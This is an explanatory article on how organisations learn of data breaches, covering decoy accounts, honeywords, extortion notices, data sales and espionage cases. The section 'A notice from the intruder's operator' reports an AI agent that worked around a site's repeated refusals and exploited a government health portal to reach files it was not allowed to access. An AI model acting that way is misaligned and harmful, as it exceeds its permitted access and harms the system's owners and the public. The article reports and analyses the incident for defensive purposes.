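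The researchers had to rule out a leak from the email provider or from their own database. They held more than 100,000 other email accounts, with the same provider and in the same database, that they had never used on any website, and nobody logged in to any of them. All 30 accounts that intruders entered were among the 8,352 identities used in registration attempts. If a thief had stolen the whole collection and picked 30 accounts at random, the chance of hitting only used ones would be (8,352/108,352)^30, which is less than 10^-33. A thief who stole only the used accounts could produce the same pattern, and DeBlasio accepts that he can't categorically exclude a leak on his side. But such a thief would also have had to enter only the accounts tied to 19 particular sites.

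Only one of the 19 breaches, at the Bitcoin forum bitcointalk.org, was already public. There were hints of two others. Users of the large startup had complained on Twitter about hijacked accounts, and when a publication reported the complaints, the company denied having a problem. Somebody had also posted a link to what they claimed was the user database of a pornography site. The researchers gave the usernames they had registered at 15 of the sites to several companies that collect stolen credentials, and none of the companies found any trace of these breaches.

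### What happened when the researchers told the sites

The researchers wrote to the other 18 sites in September and November 2016. Six owners replied, one of them for two sites, and the remaining 11 sites never answered. Some of those probably could not have received the message, including one that had no working mail server and another that forwarded its mail to an expired domain a speculator had since bought.

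| Site | First reply | What the owner found or did |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with 45 million customers | Within 10 minutes | Hired outside investigators, who found no sign of a breach; had no other explanation for the logins |
| BitTorrent site | After 6 days | Confirmed that a hacker had copied its database; saw no need to tell users because the information was already public |
| Two gaming sites with one owner | Within 30 minutes | Had a lawyer check who the researchers were; found nothing that matched the logins |
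| News feed site | After 3 days | Found database commands that an attacker might have exploited; promised to force a password reset but had not done so |
| Pornography site | Not stated | Had dismissed the system administrators and was running the site alone; planned to improve password storage but not to tell users |
| Outdoors site | Within 45 minutes | Had recently bought the site and knew of no breach; stopped replying when asked what the company would do |

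None of the owners told their users. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* (2017) quotes Alex Snoeren, the senior researcher, as "somewhat surprised no one acted on our results".

DeBlasio offers two reasons. An owner who received a Tripwire notice learned that there had been a breach, but not how the thief had got in. The notice could date the breach only to some point between the registration and the first login, a gap of more than 18 months in the most extreme case. An owner who announced a breach on this evidence would face legal and financial costs without being able to promise customers that it wouldn't happen again. The researchers could only ask owners to investigate, whereas card networks such as Visa can require it.

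The warnings also came late. According to login records, an intruder entered each of the startup's two planted email accounts once, in July 2015. The warning came about 14 months later, partly because the email provider delivered its records only occasionally. The owners of the startup and the gaming sites both complained about the delay.

### How much Tripwire could see

The 0.8% is better read as a minimum for the sites studied, because the researchers lost more than two months of login records in 2015, and a thief who never tried the passwords on email accounts would have left no trace. The rate doesn't extend to the whole web, since the researchers studied fairly popular English-language sites with open registration, and many of the web's billion sites have no user accounts to steal. In UC San Diego's article, DeBlasio nonetheless reasons from it that tens of millions of sites could be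 breached each year. The article also reports that popular sites were as likely to be hacked as unpopular ones, but according to the thesis, 19 cases are too few to determine how breaches vary with popularity.

The researchers also looked at 50 publicly known breaches that Tripwire had missed. In 22 cases the site ranked too low for them to have tried it, and in seven it wasn't in English. In 14 the program had failed at a technical step, such as a form with several pages, and in seven the site required something that the invented people couldn't supply, such as payment. A larger system could fix most of these failures. Tripwire had no working account at any of the 50 sites, so the list can't show how often it misses a breach at a site where it has one.

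An ordinary owner would have noticed little of what the intruders did with the email accounts. The provider shut down seven accounts for sending spam and forced a password reset on another. In most of the rest, the intruders seem only to have collected the mail, in some cases logging in hundreds of times through a worldwide network of proxies. A real owner might have missed this for years. Tripwire could detect the intrusion from a single login because nobody had a legitimate reason to use the accounts.

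A thief who knows about Tripwire can lower the risk of detection by testing only some of the stolen passwords. If the thief tries a random fraction f of a site's accounts and m of the accounts are planted, the chance of hitting at least one planted account is 1 − (1 − f)^m, assuming the thief has recovered the planted passwords. With two planted accounts, a thief who tests every account is certain to hit one, but a thief who tests a tenth of them has a 19% chance. With fifty, that chance would exceed 99%, but the researchers registered at most three per site because they were using the sites without permission.

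### Decoy passwords beside the real one

A site can also set traps in its own database. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes storing several false passwords, called honeywords, beside each user's real one, with all of them hashed. The user doesn't need to know the honeywords exist.

Suppose Alice's row contains 20 hashes and her real password is the seventh. A separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker stores the number 7. When Alice logs in, the website hashes what she typed, finds it in position 7 and sends "Alice, 7" to the honeychecker, which confirms the match. A thief who has stolen the table and recovered all 20 passwords can't tell which one is hers. If the thief tries the twelfth, the website sends "Alice, 12" and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

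The alarm can go to an administrator or to somebody outside the company. The site may then block the login, or let the thief into a fake system and watch. A thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets only a list of positions, which can't be used to log in. A thief who steals both the list and the table gains as much as from an ordinary theft of hashed passwords.

If each account has n − 1 decoy passwords, a thief who can't tell them from the real one picks the real one with probability 1/n. For n = 20 that is 5%, so the first attempt raises an alarm 95% of the time. If the thief tries m accounts and the choices are independent, the chance of no alarm is (1/20)^m. The last column below assumes a much better guesser, who picks the real password three times out of four.

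| Accounts tried | Chance of no alarm, decoys perfect | Chance of no alarm, thief right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 42% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 6% |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.3% |

Even poor decoys will catch a thief who wants many accounts, because each attempt risks detection. Juels and Rivest note that a 25% chance of detection per attempt could be enough to reveal that someone is exploiting a stolen password file. A thief who wants one particular account takes that risk only once, so is more likely to escape notice.

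The table applies to a thief who guesses on every account, but a real thief can skip the doubtful ones. If the thief already has Alice's passwords from other breaches and one of them is among the 20, it is almost certainly her real one. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords* points out this weakness. Password reuse, which makes credential stuffing work, therefore also helps thieves avoid the decoys. If half of a site's users have reused a password that has already leaked, a thief could attack only those users and perhaps never set off an alarm.

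Good decoys are also hard to create. They must look like passwords Alice would choose, but if an outsider who hasn't stolen the table can guess them, the site will get false alarms. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) describes making decoys indistinguishable from real passwords as a major issue in practice. *System Password Security* (2025) mentions decoys that differ from the real password by a neighbouring key on the keyboard. Those would look convincing, but Alice could presumably trigger a false alarm by mistyping her password.

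The same overview claims that using decoys "during offline cracking or login" triggers an alert. In Juels and Rivest's design, only a login can trigger one, because cracking happens on the thief's computer and sends nothing to the website or the honeychecker.

They also assume that the thief takes the password table and leaves. An intruder who stays in the system can record the real passwords as people type them, and in most of Mandiant's espionage cases the intruder stayed for a long time.

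### Fake records and decoy access keys

The same idea works for other things a thief might take. Slides from a talk at the RSA Conference, a security industry event, list decoy accounts and documents together as "honey objects". The decoys differ in which action sets off the alarm and who receives it.

The simplest decoy is a fake user account. No real person owns it, so any login is suspicious, though Juels and Rivest warn that a thief may be able to tell invented usernames from real ones. A company can also add a fake customer whose email address appears nowhere else, so that any message to that address suggests somebody has copied the customer list. This can catch a buyer of the data as well as the thief, since whoever sends the spam may not know where the list came from. Tripwire uses a similar method from outside the company.

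A decoy access key looks like the credentials a program uses to reach a cloud service but opens nothing of value. The owner leaves it in a file where an intruder would look. If somebody tries the key, the cloud provider records the attempt, and the owner can arrange for an alert. An intruder has good reason to try a key soon after finding it, so the decoy may reveal a break-in before the intruder takes anything important.

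| Planted item | What must happen | Who receives the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tripwire account | Somebody logs in to the linked email account | The email provider and the researchers, who then have to tell the site |
| Honeyword | Somebody enters it on the site's own login page | The site's administrator, or an outsider the site has chosen |
| Fake user account | Somebody logs in to it on the site | The site's administrator |
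| Fake customer record | Somebody writes to the invented customer | Whoever watches the mailbox, normally the company |
| Decoy access key | Somebody tries it on the service it appears to open | The company, through the service's records |

Apart from Tripwire, these are normally forms of self-detection, because the victim plants the item and receives the alert. They avoid the problem of tracing stolen data to its source, since each item exists in only one place, and nobody has to persuade a sceptical owner that the evidence is real.

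But each works only if the thief uses the item where somebody is watching. The thief who robbed the gaming forum has little interest in logging in there, because the passwords are more useful at email providers and shops. The forum's honeywords would trigger no alarm while the thief tried all 20 of Alice's candidates on her email account, and whichever one worked would be the real password. The email provider might notice the 19 failures, but it wouldn't know that they were the forum's decoys. Tripwire covers that gap by monitoring the email account instead, but it misses a thief who uses the passwords only on the forum.

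Thieves who only want to read what they have taken may never touch any of these traps. A fingerprint in a copied AI model has a similar limit, since somebody has to be able to examine the copy or its answers. A decoy document comes closest to detecting a thief who only reads, because it can contain a hidden link to an image on the owner's server, and opening the file sends the server a request. But a careful spy might open the file on a computer with no internet connection, and then the server would receive no request.

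## Extortion demands and stolen data put up for sale

An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, while a spy can use stolen data in secret. A thief who sells stolen data faces a weaker version of this problem, since buyers have to learn that the data exists.

### Why the extortionist has to tell the victim

Suppose publication of the stolen files would cost a company L. The company believes with probability q that the thief has them, and paying would lower the chance of publication by r. Paying is worth at most q × r × L to the company. Before the thief makes contact, q is practically zero, so the company would pay practically nothing.

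Extortionists send proof because it raises the amount a company could justify paying. In a hypothetical case, publication would cost a company $5 million, and paying would lower the chance of publication by 40 percentage points if the theft is real. If the company receives an unsupported email and sees a 10% chance that the theft is real, paying is worth up to $200,000. If the email includes a list of files from the company's own server and that probability rises to 95%, paying is worth up to $1.9 million.

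An adversary notification also avoids the tracing problem that banks and online shops face, because the thief already knows which company the data came from. But the message goes only to that company. If the company pays and the thief keeps quiet, the customers whose records were stolen may never find out unless the law requires the company to tell them.

In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, victims learned of the attack from the attacker 44% of the time, found it themselves 41% of the time, and heard about it from an outsider 15% of the time. Attackers gave the notice about three times as often as in all of Mandiant's cases, and outsiders less than half as often, probably because a ransomware attack becomes obvious to the victim before most outsiders could come across it.

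Even if nobody reads the ransom note, the company will notice the attack once the attacker encrypts its files, because employees can't open them and orders stop going out. The 41% may therefore include victims who discovered the attack only because their computers had stopped working, as well as those who caught the intruder earlier. Mandiant doesn't separate the two groups.

When attackers steal data without encrypting it, work continues as usual, so the disruption that would alert the company is missing. The only traces are log entries and outgoing traffic, which the company may never examine without a reason to. For many victims, that reason is the extortion demand.

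### The Oracle campaign: 51 days of silence

In 2025 thieves stole data from organisations running Oracle E-Business Suite, software that large organisations use for work such as accounting and purchasing. Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues reconstructed the campaign for Google and Mandiant in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
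|---|---|
| 10 July | Suspicious traffic reaches some customers' servers; investigators could not confirm that it was an attack |
| 9 August | Earliest known exploitation of the flaw |
| Mid-August | Earliest data in the file lists that the thieves later sent as proof |
| 29 September | First extortion emails go to company executives |
| 2 October | Oracle says the thieves may have used flaws that it fixed in July |
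| 4 October | Oracle tells customers to install an emergency patch |

The first emails came 51 days after the earliest known exploitation, or 81 days after it if the traffic of 10 July was also an attack. CrowdStrike, another security firm, also dates the first known exploitation to 9 August but warns that the date could change. Some victims may have waited more or less time, since the thieves did not break into every server on the same day and may not have written to every company on 29 September.

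The thieves broke in without a password. They sent a request to a part of the software that was reachable from the internet, stored malicious code in the database as a template, and ran it by requesting a preview of the template. Most of their tools ran in the server's memory, so a search of its disk might have missed them. One tool disguised its outgoing messages as the start of an ordinary encrypted connection. The templates stayed in the database under names that began with "TMP" or "DEF", and an administrator could have found them with a short query, but had no reason to run it until somebody had worked out how the attack operated.

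The wait was much longer than the 7-day median for intrusions that attackers announced in 2025. The thieves were exploiting a *zero-day*, a flaw that the supplier had not yet fixed, and a demand to one victim would have warned the others. Ukhanov and colleagues point out that staying quiet let the thieves take data from many organisations without alerting defenders. Oracle released an emergency patch five days after the first emails. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told CyberScoop that he believed the campaign had affected dozens of organisations.

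An attacker who encrypts files can't easily wait like this, because the first locked server reveals the attack. Stealing data without encrypting it lets the thief choose when the victim finds out.

The senders claimed to be from Cl0p, a criminal brand whose users had stolen data through flaws in several file transfer products since late 2020, usually contacting victims some weeks later. Anyone can use that name, but the emails gave two contact addresses that had been on Cl0p's own website since at least May 2025, which supported the claim. Several organisations also received genuine lists of files from their own Oracle systems, which supported the claim that data had been stolen. The thieves did not name a price, since groups of this kind usually do that only after someone with authority to negotiate has replied.

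By 9 October, no victim of the campaign had appeared on Cl0p's leak site, where the group names companies and publishes their files. So for at least ten days after the first emails, outsiders could not tell from the site whose data had been stolen.

The emails did expose a different set of victims. The thieves sent them from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of hijacked accounts at unrelated organisations, probably using passwords that malware had copied and criminals had sold on underground forums. Each email was therefore visible misuse of a stolen password, and it showed the address of the hijacked account. An executive who received one could have used that address to warn the account's owner, but was presumably preoccupied with the threat to publish their own files.

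Victims can also lose evidence while a thief waits, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, which Mandiant describes as the standard. A company that did so would have lost its logs from 10 July on about 8 October, nine days after the first emails, and its logs from 9 August in early November. If a thief waits more than 90 days to make a claim, the victim may be unable to confirm it or rule it out.

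### When the data goes up for sale

When stolen data is put up for sale instead, the seller posts an advertisement, often with a sample, and a researcher, journalist or investigator who sees it tells the company. If the advertisement names the company, the seller has already identified the source. If it doesn't, someone has to match the records to their source, as the New England bank did when it bought back its own cards.

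The genetic testing company 23andMe had many chances to discover the theft of its data before the data went on sale in 2023. The intruders used credential stuffing to get into about 14,000 accounts. Through a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives, they then obtained information about roughly 6.9 million people, or almost 500 for each hijacked account.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published the findings of their joint investigation into the company in June 2025. According to the UK regulator, the attack began in April 2023 and had its first intense period in May. The company looked into some unauthorised activity in July but treated it as isolated. In August, somebody claimed to have stolen data on more than 10 million users, and the company dismissed the claim as a hoax. Another wave of logins followed in September. The company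 started a full investigation only in October, when an employee found the stolen data advertised on Reddit.

Dismissing the August claim was understandable, since people often make such claims without having stolen anything, but it was a mistake to judge it separately from what the company had seen in July. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that only 2% of such claims are true, and that 80% of companies whose data has been stolen will have noticed unauthorised activity in the previous month, compared with 5% of other companies. By Bayes' rule, noticing such activity changes the odds that the claim is true from 2:98 to (2 × 80):(98 × 5), or 160:490, which is a probability of about 25%. A one-in-four chance that the company had lost millions of people's genetic information would justify a proper search.

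The discovery is also hard to classify. It was self-detection by the usual definition because an employee found the advertisement, but the employee learned of the theft from Reddit, as any outsider could have. Some breaches that companies report as found internally may also have surfaced because an employee happened to be the first to see the stolen data being misused.

The 2024 thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, began to come to light through the stolen records. Mandiant reported in June 2024 that it had received intelligence in April about a set of database records and later determined that they came from one customer's Snowflake account. Mandiant told the customer, which hired it to investigate. The thief had logged in with a password that malware had stolen earlier, and the account didn't require a second proof of identity.

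Mandiant did not say where it obtained the records, so they may have come from an advertisement, a private contact or a criminal's server. The thieves later advertised victims' data and extorted many of the victims. On 22 May, after learning that the thefts went well beyond one customer, Mandiant contacted Snowflake, and the two companies eventually notified about 165 organisations that might have been exposed.

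One set of traced records thus led to warnings for companies whose data nobody outside had yet recognised. Unlike a bank looking for a common point of purchase, the investigators already knew the shared supplier and what the intruder's logins looked like, so they could look for the same signs among the supplier's other customers. The figure of 165 counts potentially exposed organisations, so it overstates the number of thefts by an unknown amount.

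At least one Snowflake customer did not need the warning. Live Nation, which owns the ticket seller Ticketmaster, told American regulators that on 20 May 2024 it had identified unauthorised activity in a cloud database, a week before a criminal offered its users' data for sale.

### Checking a sample, and claims that turn out to be false

Anyone can claim to have stolen a company's data. A seller may have invented the data, collected it from public web pages or repackaged data from an old theft, so whoever finds a sample has to check it before notifying anyone.

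The easiest check on data offered for sale is whether it is old. If 980 of 1,000 email and password pairs already appear in earlier leaks, the seller has probably repackaged those leaks. If only 300 do, earlier leaks don't explain the other 700. An overlap of 300 is normal even in a new theft, because people reuse passwords.

An investigator can also check whether the people in the sample are customers of the company. If 20 people picked at random from the sample all have accounts with a shop that few people use, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, as it was for the 19 cards used at Target. But a forger can pass this test without access to the shop's database. The forger can use credential stuffing to build a list of customers whose passwords work, then sell it as the shop's stolen user table.

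More convincing evidence comes from details that a login page doesn't reveal, such as internal customer numbers, the exact time each account was created, or a column that the company never shows to anyone. An outsider usually can't verify these alone, but can ask some of the people in the sample whether their entries are right, or send a few rows to the company to check against its records. When 23andMe's data appeared, the news site TechCrunch instead compared it with family records that amateur genealogists had already put online, and some of the genetic details matched.

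A genuine sample of stolen data can still be attributed to the wrong company. In June 2024 LockBit, a ransomware group, claimed to have stolen data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it released came from Evolve Bank & Trust. Records can also come from a supplier that held a copy. In 2021 a criminal offered data on about 70 million people and said it came from the phone company AT&T. AT&T replied that the data did not appear to come from its systems. After a large set of the data circulated openly in March 2024, AT&T acknowledged that it contained information specific to its customers, dating from 2019 or earlier and covering about 73 million current and former account holders. The company said it did not yet know whether the data had come from AT&T or one of its vendors.

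The data was genuine, though it was recycled by 2024. A researcher who discarded it because of its age would have missed that the company had not yet warned the affected customers. The age of stolen data can show whether a theft is new, but not whether the victim has dealt with it.

### Sales that nobody sees

Outsiders can act only on the advertisements they find. A seller who already knows a buyer doesn't need to advertise, and whether advertising is profitable depends partly on how much the data is still worth after the theft is discovered.

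A hypothetical trade secret is worth $200,000 to a buyer while its owner is unaware of the theft, and $20,000 once the owner knows. If a public listing has an 80% chance of alerting the owner, the seller can expect 0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $20,000, or $56,000, from listing it. The seller would do better to accept a private offer of $100,000, and the owner would hear nothing. But a list of names and dates of birth keeps most of its value after discovery because people can't change their dates of birth, so its seller loses little by advertising it publicly.

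If sellers reason like this, the advertisements that researchers see will over-represent personal data and under-represent secrets. Nobody can measure private sales directly, but there is a related sign in the trade in access, where one criminal breaks into a network and passes the entry on to another. Mandiant found that the median time between the first break-in and this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The firm takes this to mean that the two groups increasingly work together from the start, instead of one selling access later on underground markets. That leaves fewer advertisements for investigators watching those markets to find.

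A group can also combine extortion with selling the data. If it lists only the victims who refuse to pay, a count of names on leak sites omits an unknown number of successful extortions.

### A notice from the intruder's operator

In September 2026 the Australian government announced a breach in which nobody had demanded money, offered data for sale or, as far as investigators knew, misused anything. The intruder was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and its operator, OpenAI, reported the intrusion.

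The target was a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had opened public and non-public files, and that the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. OpenAI had given an internal model questions about public spending on medicine. Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese* reports that the agent looked for ways around the blocks when the site repeatedly refused its requests.

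Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes an email in which OpenAI described what its model did. According to the email, the model found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or credentials, or kept any lasting access. OpenAI told Information Age, for its article *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, that the model had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

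Nothing in this case would have prompted an outsider to complain. The agent seems to have sought the statistics to answer a test question. The server held traces, including the test file, but the government's systems did not detect the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

OpenAI found the Medicare incident in its own records, during an extensive review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. The review covered billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age, and the security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The discovery therefore depended on somebody noticing the separate breach at Hugging Face.

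The breach took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. By Australian dates, OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of it and at least 29 more to report it on 10 September, 83 days in all. OpenAI sent the report to an email address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The website owners who received Tripwire's warnings were also slow to act, but they had to rely on an outsider's inference, whereas OpenAI offered the agency its supporting evidence.

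Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because its staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He added that OpenAI now monitors models in training tests in real time, which had allowed it to report another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

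Whether this counts as adversary notification depends on whether OpenAI counts as the attacker. It ran the intruder but, by its account, never intended the intrusion. Either way, the usual reasoning about motive doesn't apply, because an extortionist reports a theft to get paid, while OpenAI had no demand to make and could expect criticism, which it received. OpenAI also had a record of what the intruder did, which the victim of an ordinary hacker can't consult.

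That record helps the victim only if the operator searches it and is willing to report what it finds. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusions into Australian government websites, a claim outsiders can't easily check. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the Australian government later proposed a law that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose such incidents quickly and would let a regulator impose significant penalties on those that don't comply.

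## Espionage: stolen material used out of sight, and the cases where it later showed

Unlike OpenAI, which reported its own agent's intrusion into the Medicare website, a spy service won't report its intrusions. It also doesn't need to find a buyer for the stolen data or collect a ransom.

### How a spy service uses stolen records

A spy service that has copied a foreign ministry's personnel files can compare them with the staff list of one of the ministry's embassies to look for intelligence officers posing as diplomats. Anyone on the list without a file may work for an intelligence agency. In September 2015 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution, because China could have made this comparison with records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

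The same records help spy services choose recruits. Americans who apply for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their debts, drug use, psychiatric treatment, relatives abroad and foreign contacts. A spy service with those answers can search for people who have both access to secrets and money trouble, and stolen credit files would show who has since fallen behind on payments.

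The first of the four steps, use, is therefore likely. The second fails because the searches run on the service's own computers, so no bank sees a charge, no customer loses access to an account, and no stolen data is advertised on a marketplace. The person whose file came up may get a friendly message from a "consultant" who offers to pay for a short report. Some people report such approaches to their employer's security office, but they can't tell from the message how the sender chose them, and recruiters also find people through public profiles.

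When a spy service uses stolen data to identify another agency's officers, that agency has the best chance of noticing. In December 2020 the journalist Zach Dorfman reported in *Foreign Policy* that around 2013 the CIA had begun to see Chinese operatives following its undercover officers in Africa and Europe, sometimes from the moment the officers cleared passport control. His sources, unnamed former US officials, believed that China was identifying the officers with the help of stolen data.

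Even so, the CIA could see only that somebody had recognised its officers. It had to work out whether the source was an informant, a careless officer or one of several data thefts. The OPM breach is an obvious candidate, but the intruders copied OPM's background-check files in mid-2014, so those files can't explain a pattern that began a year earlier. An agency that did find the source would also have good reason to keep it secret, so the organisation that lost the data might never find out.

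Spies also tend to have months to copy files before anyone finds them. Mandiant's 2025 median time to detection was 122 days for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, compared with 14 days overall. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool for keeping access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. A company that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days would have no logs from the first 303 days of an intrusion that long, including the break-in. Mandiant warns that a company may have to assume the worst and announce that if it can't establish what the intruder took.

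The espionage median would probably be higher if it included intrusions that nobody finds. If, hypothetically, one espionage intrusion in three were never discovered, the median for all of them would be the 75th percentile of the discovered ones, which must be at least 122 days and could be several times that.

### Equifax: a theft without a market

In 2017, thieves stole the personal details of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records. The details included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. According to a December 2018 report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, the thieves entered through a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files, using a known flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. They stayed for 76 days and ran about 9,000 database queries, of which 265 returned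 personal data.

Equifax had a device that decrypted traffic to look for intruders, but the security certificate it needed had expired. When staff replaced the certificate 19 months later, on 29 July 2017, they immediately noticed suspicious traffic. Equifax detected the breach itself, without relying on any misuse of the data. It announced the breach on 7 September.

In February 2019, 17 months after Equifax announced its breach, CNBC interviewed bank executives, intelligence officials and people who search criminal markets for stolen data. None of them had seen the Equifax records for sale or in use. Most of the experts who knew the case had come to believe that a foreign government had taken the records to find and recruit spies.

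A year later, on 10 February 2020, the US Justice Department announced an indictment of four members of China's People's Liberation Army for the theft. Prosecutors alleged that the four had sent their traffic through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries to hide its origin. The FBI's deputy director, David Bowdich, said that officials had still seen no sign of anyone using the data. The allegations fit what the experts had inferred from the lack of visible misuse, but no court has tested them because the defendants have not stood trial.

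Experts could guess who took the Equifax records partly because the records never surfaced, but they could do this only because Equifax already knew about the theft. The absence of the records could not have alerted Equifax to it.

### The Office of Personnel Management: two intruders, two discoveries

OPM, which keeps records on US government employees, learned of its intruders in two ways. A September 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff describes the sequence of events.

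On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had reported data leaving the agency's network. The third party had seen the theft itself rather than any later use of the data. OPM watched the intruder for two months and expelled it on 27 May, but missed a second intruder that had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials.

The second intruder copied the background-check files in July and August 2014, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in early 2015. On 15 April 2015 a contractor on OPM's security team noticed a machine on the network contacting opmsecurity.org, a web address that did not belong to OPM. It was registered under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America. OPM had again detected the intrusion itself, 343 days after the login and about eight months after the background-check files were copied.

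Nobody has publicly shown that a criminal used the OPM data. In June 2018 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas in a Virginia loan fraud and said the fraudsters had used identities stolen from OPM. It later withdrew the statement because the victims also had employers and home towns in common, so their details could have leaked from somewhere else. The OPM breach covered about 22 million people, many of them government workers, so a fraud against government workers near a naval base will include many people whose data was in the breach, even if the fraudsters got their data elsewhere. Banks face the same problem when many defrauded customers have used their cards at a popular supermarket, because many other customers have shopped there too.

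### What silence proves

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody stole its data last year, and it has heard nothing. How reassured it should be depends on how often a theft of that kind leads to notice. If P is the starting chance of theft and n is the chance that such a theft would have come to the company's attention by now, Bayes' rule gives

P(theft, given silence) = P × (1 − n) / (P × (1 − n) + 1 − P)

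The formula assumes that a company with no theft never gets a false warning. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Chance that such a theft leads to notice | Chance of theft after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

The 80% row might describe a large theft of payment cards. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 100 have lost data, and 80 of those hear about it. Of the 920 companies that hear nothing, 20 have been robbed, or about 2%. The 5% row might describe the theft of a negotiating position. Only five of the 100 robbed companies hear about it, so 95 of the 995 that hear nothing have been robbed. That is about 9.5%, close to the 10% rate among all 1,000 companies.

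The gap grows over time. If each year carries a separate 10% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 65%. Ten years of silence lower that to about 20% for the company with the cards, but only to about 63% for the company with the negotiating position. For a firm that holds both kinds of data, ten years without fraud reports from its card issuers make it much less likely that its card data was stolen, but barely change the chance that its negotiating position was.

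Notice can come from any source, including the company's own monitoring. If the second company installs monitoring that would catch half of the quiet thefts, n, the chance that a theft is noticed, rises from 5% to 52.5%. A year without notice then lowers the chance that a theft occurred to 5%, because a theft would now be much more likely to be noticed.

The experts' reading of Equifax uses the same probabilities to infer who stole the data. Suppose the theft is certain and the thief is equally likely to be a criminal or a spy. If visible misuse follows 80% of thefts by criminals and 5% of thefts by spies, a lack of visible misuse is 4.75 times as likely with a spy (0.95/0.2). If no visible misuse appears, the thief is therefore 83% likely to be a spy.

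The result depends heavily on the assumption that 80% of criminal thefts would have led to misuse traceable to Equifax. If only 30% would have, the probability that the thief was a spy falls to 58%. Tracing is difficult because a bank that sees a fraudulent loan in an Equifax victim's name can't tell that the Social Security number came from Equifax, since other companies have lost the same numbers. The absence of traced fraud is therefore weak evidence of espionage. The absence of a bulk sale is stronger evidence, because an offer of 147 million fresh credit records would have attracted attention, but a criminal might also have judged the records too dangerous to sell.

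### A turbine that ran the wrong software

American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts company, supplied the electronics and control software for wind turbines made by its largest customer, the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel. At the start of 2011, Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

According to the 2013 US indictment, Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who downloaded source code from a company computer in Wisconsin on 7 March 2011. The code controlled how a turbine responds to dips in grid voltage, during which it must stay connected. With the code, Sinovel could equip its turbines without paying AMSC.

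AMSC felt the effect within weeks, when Sinovel stopped accepting shipments, but at first it thought Sinovel had too much stock. The theft came to light in June, about three months after the download. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2012 that AMSC's engineers were testing a Sinovel turbine in the Gobi Desert when its blades kept turning after they should have stopped. The engineers copied the software from the turbine's controller and sent it to colleagues in Austria, who found that it was a version AMSC had never released to Sinovel.

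An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic the same year, after he confessed. American prosecutors also showed that Sinovel had installed software compiled from the stolen code in turbines in Massachusetts, near AMSC's headquarters. A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and the company agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

This was downstream misuse because it happened in another company's turbine, but AMSC detected it itself. Its engineers could spot the misuse and trace it in a single step because they had the original to compare with what they found in the cabinet. An ordinary wind farm operator would have seen a working turbine. AMSC's engineers were there only because they were still servicing their customer's machines, and a thief who had sold no turbines with AMSC parts would have had no reason to let them in.

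### Hacking tools that gave away their origin

On 6 May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group it calls Buckeye had been attacking targets with tools belonging to the Equation Group, a team widely believed to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Researchers have linked Buckeye to Chinese intelligence. The earliest attack Symantec found was in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and another followed about an hour later against an educational institution in Belgium.

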